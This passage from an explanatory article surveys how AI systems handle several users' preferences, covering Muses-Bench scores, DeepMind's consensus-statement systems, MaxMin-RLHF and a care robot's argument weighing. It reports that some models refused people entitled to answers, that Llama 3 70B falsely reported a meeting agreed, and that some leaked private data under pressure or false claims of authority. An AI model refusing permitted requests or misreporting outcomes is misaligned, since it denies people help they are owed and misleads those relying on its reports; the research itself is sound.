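In the second task, the model controls access to something like a salary database. A human resources director may see it and an engineer may not, but the engineer might falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. Separate scores measure how well the model withholds information from the wrong people and how well it helps the right ones. In the third task, the model arranges a meeting by asking people when they are free, and it succeeds only if the time suits everyone who has to attend.

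| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
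| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of all 26 models but failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings. Weaker models often settled on a time before asking everyone, and Llama 3 70B reported that everyone had agreed after one participant had said they couldn't come. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 kept secrets almost perfectly, but partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. GPT-5.2 also accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted. Models kept secrets less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

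Yang and colleagues reran the tasks on four of the models with a single user, to see how much of the difficulty came from having several. Having several users caused most of the difficulty with meetings. When one organiser answered for everybody from their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points, although the constraints were the same. The results for instructions are less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 91% of instructions correctly when colleagues agreed and 74% when they conflicted, but its score fell just as much, from 87% to 67%, in single-user versions of the same tasks. The tasks in the conflict set were probably harder for other reasons. Qwen3-30B fell from 69% to 60% with several users but not in the single-user versions, so conflict does seem to have caused that drop.

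The presence of other people seems to have made GPT-5.2 more guarded with everyone. It leaked private information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker and in none when legitimate users were also there. But it was also 39 points less helpful to legitimate users when others were present.

Another language model played the colleagues in the second and third tasks, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success at arranging meetings by 3 to 28 points. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

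Muses-Bench also supplies the priorities. In the first task, the person with more authority takes precedence; in the second, a list specifies who is authorised; and in the third, everybody who must attend counts equally. Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with an explicit policy and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A perfect score would show that a model knows the chief executive outranks the engineer, but not which plan it would pick for the housemates, neither of whom outranks the other, or why.

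### Statements that a group can accept

Some older systems do have a rule for combining preferences. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes one that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind. People in small groups in the UK each wrote a short paragraph answering a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model drafted 16 statements for the group from these paragraphs. A reward model then used each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system used a welfare function from the power family to combine the predictions for each draft into a score, and showed the group the draft with the highest score.

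For simplicity, Bakker and colleagues assumed that the predicted scores were comparable between people. In the main tests they used the utilitarian rule. Groups preferred the resulting statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred their favorite statement to their favorite paragraph by another group member 65% of the time. In 41% of rounds where the question had split the group, some statement won at least mild agreement from every member. People agreed less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, when the system had secretly left out their paragraph, so it wasn't just writing things that anybody would like.

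Bakker and colleagues also compared the utilitarian rule with maximin and Nash welfare, and found no reliable difference in either the group's average agreement or that of its least satisfied member. The choice of rule could still matter, because all 16 drafts came from one model reading the same paragraphs and may have been too similar for the rules to produce different results. People agreed only slightly more with a draft selected by ranking than with an unranked draft from the same model.

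A statement is also unusually easy for people to share. The three rules gave the same result for the housemates' evening because plan B was available, and a writer can often create an option like plan B by including something for everyone. In an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and one wanted them lower, to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote that limits "are currently appropriate", but that drivers should learn more about how speed affects pollution. The statement included the third person's concern about pollution but not their view that limits should be lower. If the group had been setting a speed limit, that person would not have got what they wanted.

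DeepMind researchers returned to the problem in October 2024 with the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it as a simulated election. The machine drafts perhaps 32 statements, predicts how each group member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule such as the Schulze method to choose a winner. Members can then criticise the winner in writing, and the machine repeats the process using their criticisms.

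The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, and takes the smallest majority in each chain as that chain's strength. In the earlier example of a cycle, 65% preferred A to B, 75% preferred B to C and 60% preferred C to A. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 65%, more than the 60% who preferred C to A. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 60%, less than the 65% who preferred A to B. So A wins, whereas pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranked B first. Like the Borda rule, the Schulze method doesn't compare one person's scores with another's, and it ignores how strongly people feel.

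*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest majority, but even matching a human mediator is a good result for a system that can work with many groups at once. The paper also reports an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. If people are supposed to reason their way to a view together, a machine that searches for wording they will accept may be doing work they should do themselves.

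*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine describe where people disagree instead of looking for consensus. It also describes generative social choice, a method by Fish and colleagues that produces several statements, each representing part of the group. With 100 people and five statements, the model looks for a statement that satisfies its 20th most satisfied reader as much as possible, so it has to write for at least 20 people. It then sets those 20 aside and writes for the rest. Producing several statements suits a report on public opinion, but two housemates who share a kitchen speaker can play only one thing at a time.

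A more recent paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), applies maximin to the search for wording. It uses questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's data to compare search methods by how well they serve the least satisfied person. For each person, it prompts a language model to write exactly what that person thinks, then measures how surprising the group's statement would be as that model's output. The score is the largest surprise across the group. This measure is easy to run because nobody has to rate anything, but that also means a good score doesn't show that the least satisfied person would accept the statement.

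### Training for the worst-off group

A chatbot with millions of users can't take a vote before each reply, so other researchers build the rule for combining preferences into training. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first measured how a single reward learned from everyone's pooled choices affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the learned reward predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

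Their alternative learns one reward function for each group, without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It starts with two reward functions and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that person's answers more probable. It then refits each function to the annotators assigned to it and repeats the process. After four rounds, it had sorted every simulated annotator correctly. The chatbot is then trained using maximin, with groups in place of people. At each step, the method finds the group with the lower average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward. The method needs a record of which answers came from the same person, but developers typically discard this information.

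The table gives win rates against the original chatbot for each of the two groups, as GPT-4 judged them on 50 prompts.

| Test | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, groups equal | One reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

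The middle column is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, which seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. Against that column, the worse-off group gained 5.5 points in the first test, 0.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. With 50 prompts, one prompt changes the score by about two points. The gains look larger next to the last column, where the minority did worse than with the original chatbot.

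*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF, though meant to protect minorities, produced replies that scored significantly worse by the minority's own standard as the minority's share of the data fell. The likely reason is that a few people's answers are not enough to learn their reward function well, and maximin can't protect a group if that function is wrong. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning what the groups have in common from everybody's answers, so that the majority's data also helps in learning the minority's reward function.

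Maximin requires knowing which group is worse off, and more data can't settle this because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding ten to all of one group's scores would make training favor the other group almost regardless of what the chatbot did. A designer could set each group's score for the original chatbot to zero and protect whichever group had gained less since. Like the baseline in Nash welfare, this one is a choice, and it treats the original chatbot as equally good for both groups. A group's average also hides the individuals within it, and a rule that compares only groups doesn't protect someone who fits neither well.

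Sources disagree about how widely this has been adopted. *SharedRep-RLHF* calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some of the work connecting chatbot training to social choice as preprint-level and not settled practice. Researchers have also tried other rules. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues that learns a reward for each party and trains one policy under Nash, utilitarian or maximin welfare.

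*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures each group's result against the best fixed lottery over answers for that group alone. By this standard, plan B gives each housemate two thirds of what they could have had, 0.4 out of 0.6. The measure doesn't require comparing one housemate's units with the other's. The paper proves limits on how far each group can fall short when its members' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It extends the distortion results of Gölz and colleagues, which covered only the population as a whole.

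### Weighing reasons

The systems described so far use people's preferences but not the reasons behind them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots to weigh those reasons. In its example, a robot tests how frail an older person is, partly by watching them balance and walk. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the older person would rather stop, or the other way round. Before the session, each picks the arguments they agree with from a list the researchers drew up with health professionals and care recipients. The robot adds arguments based on what it observes, such as a risk of falling.

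Every argument and every option starts with a base score, usually 0.5. Let E be the total strength of the arguments for an option minus the total strength of those against it. The option's final strength is then

0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and

0.5 − 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²) if E is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the tests, and the older person gives one against, that they are short of time. For repeating, E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6, and by the same calculation not repeating gets 0.4. The robot decides to repeat the tests, but then the person loses their balance. The robot's argument about falling now has a strength of 0.6, because the lost balance supports it, and E for repeating drops to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the robot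 stops repeating the tests.

Anyone can follow this calculation and see which reason decided the result, which is hard to do with a trained reward model. A new reason can also change the result immediately, without retraining. But the result depends on how the designers divide and arrange the arguments. If they had merged the caregiver's two arguments into one, the options would have tied at the start, just as adding a paraphrase could change the winner in pooled training. In the paper's example with every argument active, an argument that bears directly on repeating the test changes that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while one that only supports another argument changes it by about 0.01. So "I'm short of time" counts for much more than "a family member is waiting", which the designers placed underneath it.

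The base scores act as weights between people. Civit and colleagues consider giving a caregiver's arguments about health a higher score, since the caregiver may know more, but warn that this could override the older person's autonomy. Their evaluation covered every combination of arguments that the two people and the robot might make. When the caregiver wanted to repeat a test and the older person didn't, the robot repeated it in 13% of the combinations. With the roles reversed, it did so in under 2%. These rates are low mostly because of the arguments about falling, and without those they rise to 39% and 25%. All these figures are shares of possible combinations, many of which may never occur. No caregiver or patient experienced the robot's decisions, and Civit and colleagues say the method still needs real-world and long-term testing.

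### Sharing an assistant, or living near one

People already share assistants designed for one person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of such sharing, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, and extracted 118 distinct risks. The studies supported 94 of these with their own evidence and the rest by argument. The review left out studies that identified no risk, so it can't show how often sharing goes badly. It does show where researchers have looked, since 31 of the risks concern companies and other organisations and only six concern households and families.

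To learn two housemates' preferences separately, an assistant has to know which of them is speaking. Studies in homes, care settings and shared cars found that assistants sometimes attached one person's history to another, and that nearby voices could alter someone else's request. Some researchers have built assistants that recognise speakers and keep a separate profile for each, which helps with people the assistant knows.

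Sharing an account also changes how people use it. People left out sensitive details, edited their prompts, deleted their history or moved to private accounts because somebody else might look. Some people did look, and used what they found in arguments. Parents read their children's conversations or required them to ask permission. These users were hiding things from one another rather than competing for the system's help, but their records would still mislead a system that learned from them.

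Assistants also affect people who never use them. Chen and colleagues count 15 cases in which a microphone, a camera or the assistant's own output involved somebody nearby, and eight in which the user's emails, messages or files contained information about someone else. An assistant with access to a mailbox can combine scattered messages to infer something sensitive about a friend of its user. The friend has preferences about this but gives no demonstrations and answers no comparisons, so none of the learning methods would detect them. Some systems filter out bystanders' voices or images before the model processes them. Filtering out a dinner guest's voice protects the guest's privacy but also prevents the assistant from hearing the guest ask for the music to be turned down.

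Giving each person their own assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested for people who can't agree, brings different problems. In the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, an assistant negotiating for one person could give in to pressure from the other side, reveal how far its user was prepared to go, or make concessions against that user's interests. Instructions to stay loyal helped, but assistants with such instructions could also refuse reasonable requests. If one housemate's assistant is easier to pressure, that housemate will get less of what they want, even though nobody decided they should.

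Planning for a group comes closest to the problem of the evening plans. Chen and colleagues' GroupTravelBench tests how well assistants plan a trip for several people. The assistants learned people's preferences incompletely, broke some of the group's constraints and served some members better than others. Among the 58 studies, the reviewers found no method that reliably turns several people's preferences and negotiated limits into a plan that is both workable and fair. For 32 of the 118 risks, researchers had built or tested some response, and for 70 they had only proposed one. The review excluded papers that presented a multi-user method without tracing a risk, so there may be more working remedies than the reviewers found.

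Very little of this work has followed the same people for long. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, and no session lasted more than about an hour. Civit and colleagues designed their robot to meet each patient once. Simulated people supplied the preferences in MaxMin-RLHF and most of the conversation in Muses-Bench. None of these studies had an assistant learn from one real household over several months while making choices for its members. Only a study like that could show whether housemates start to exaggerate their preferences once they notice whose music gets played, or whether someone who doesn't get their choice one day is content to wait until the next.
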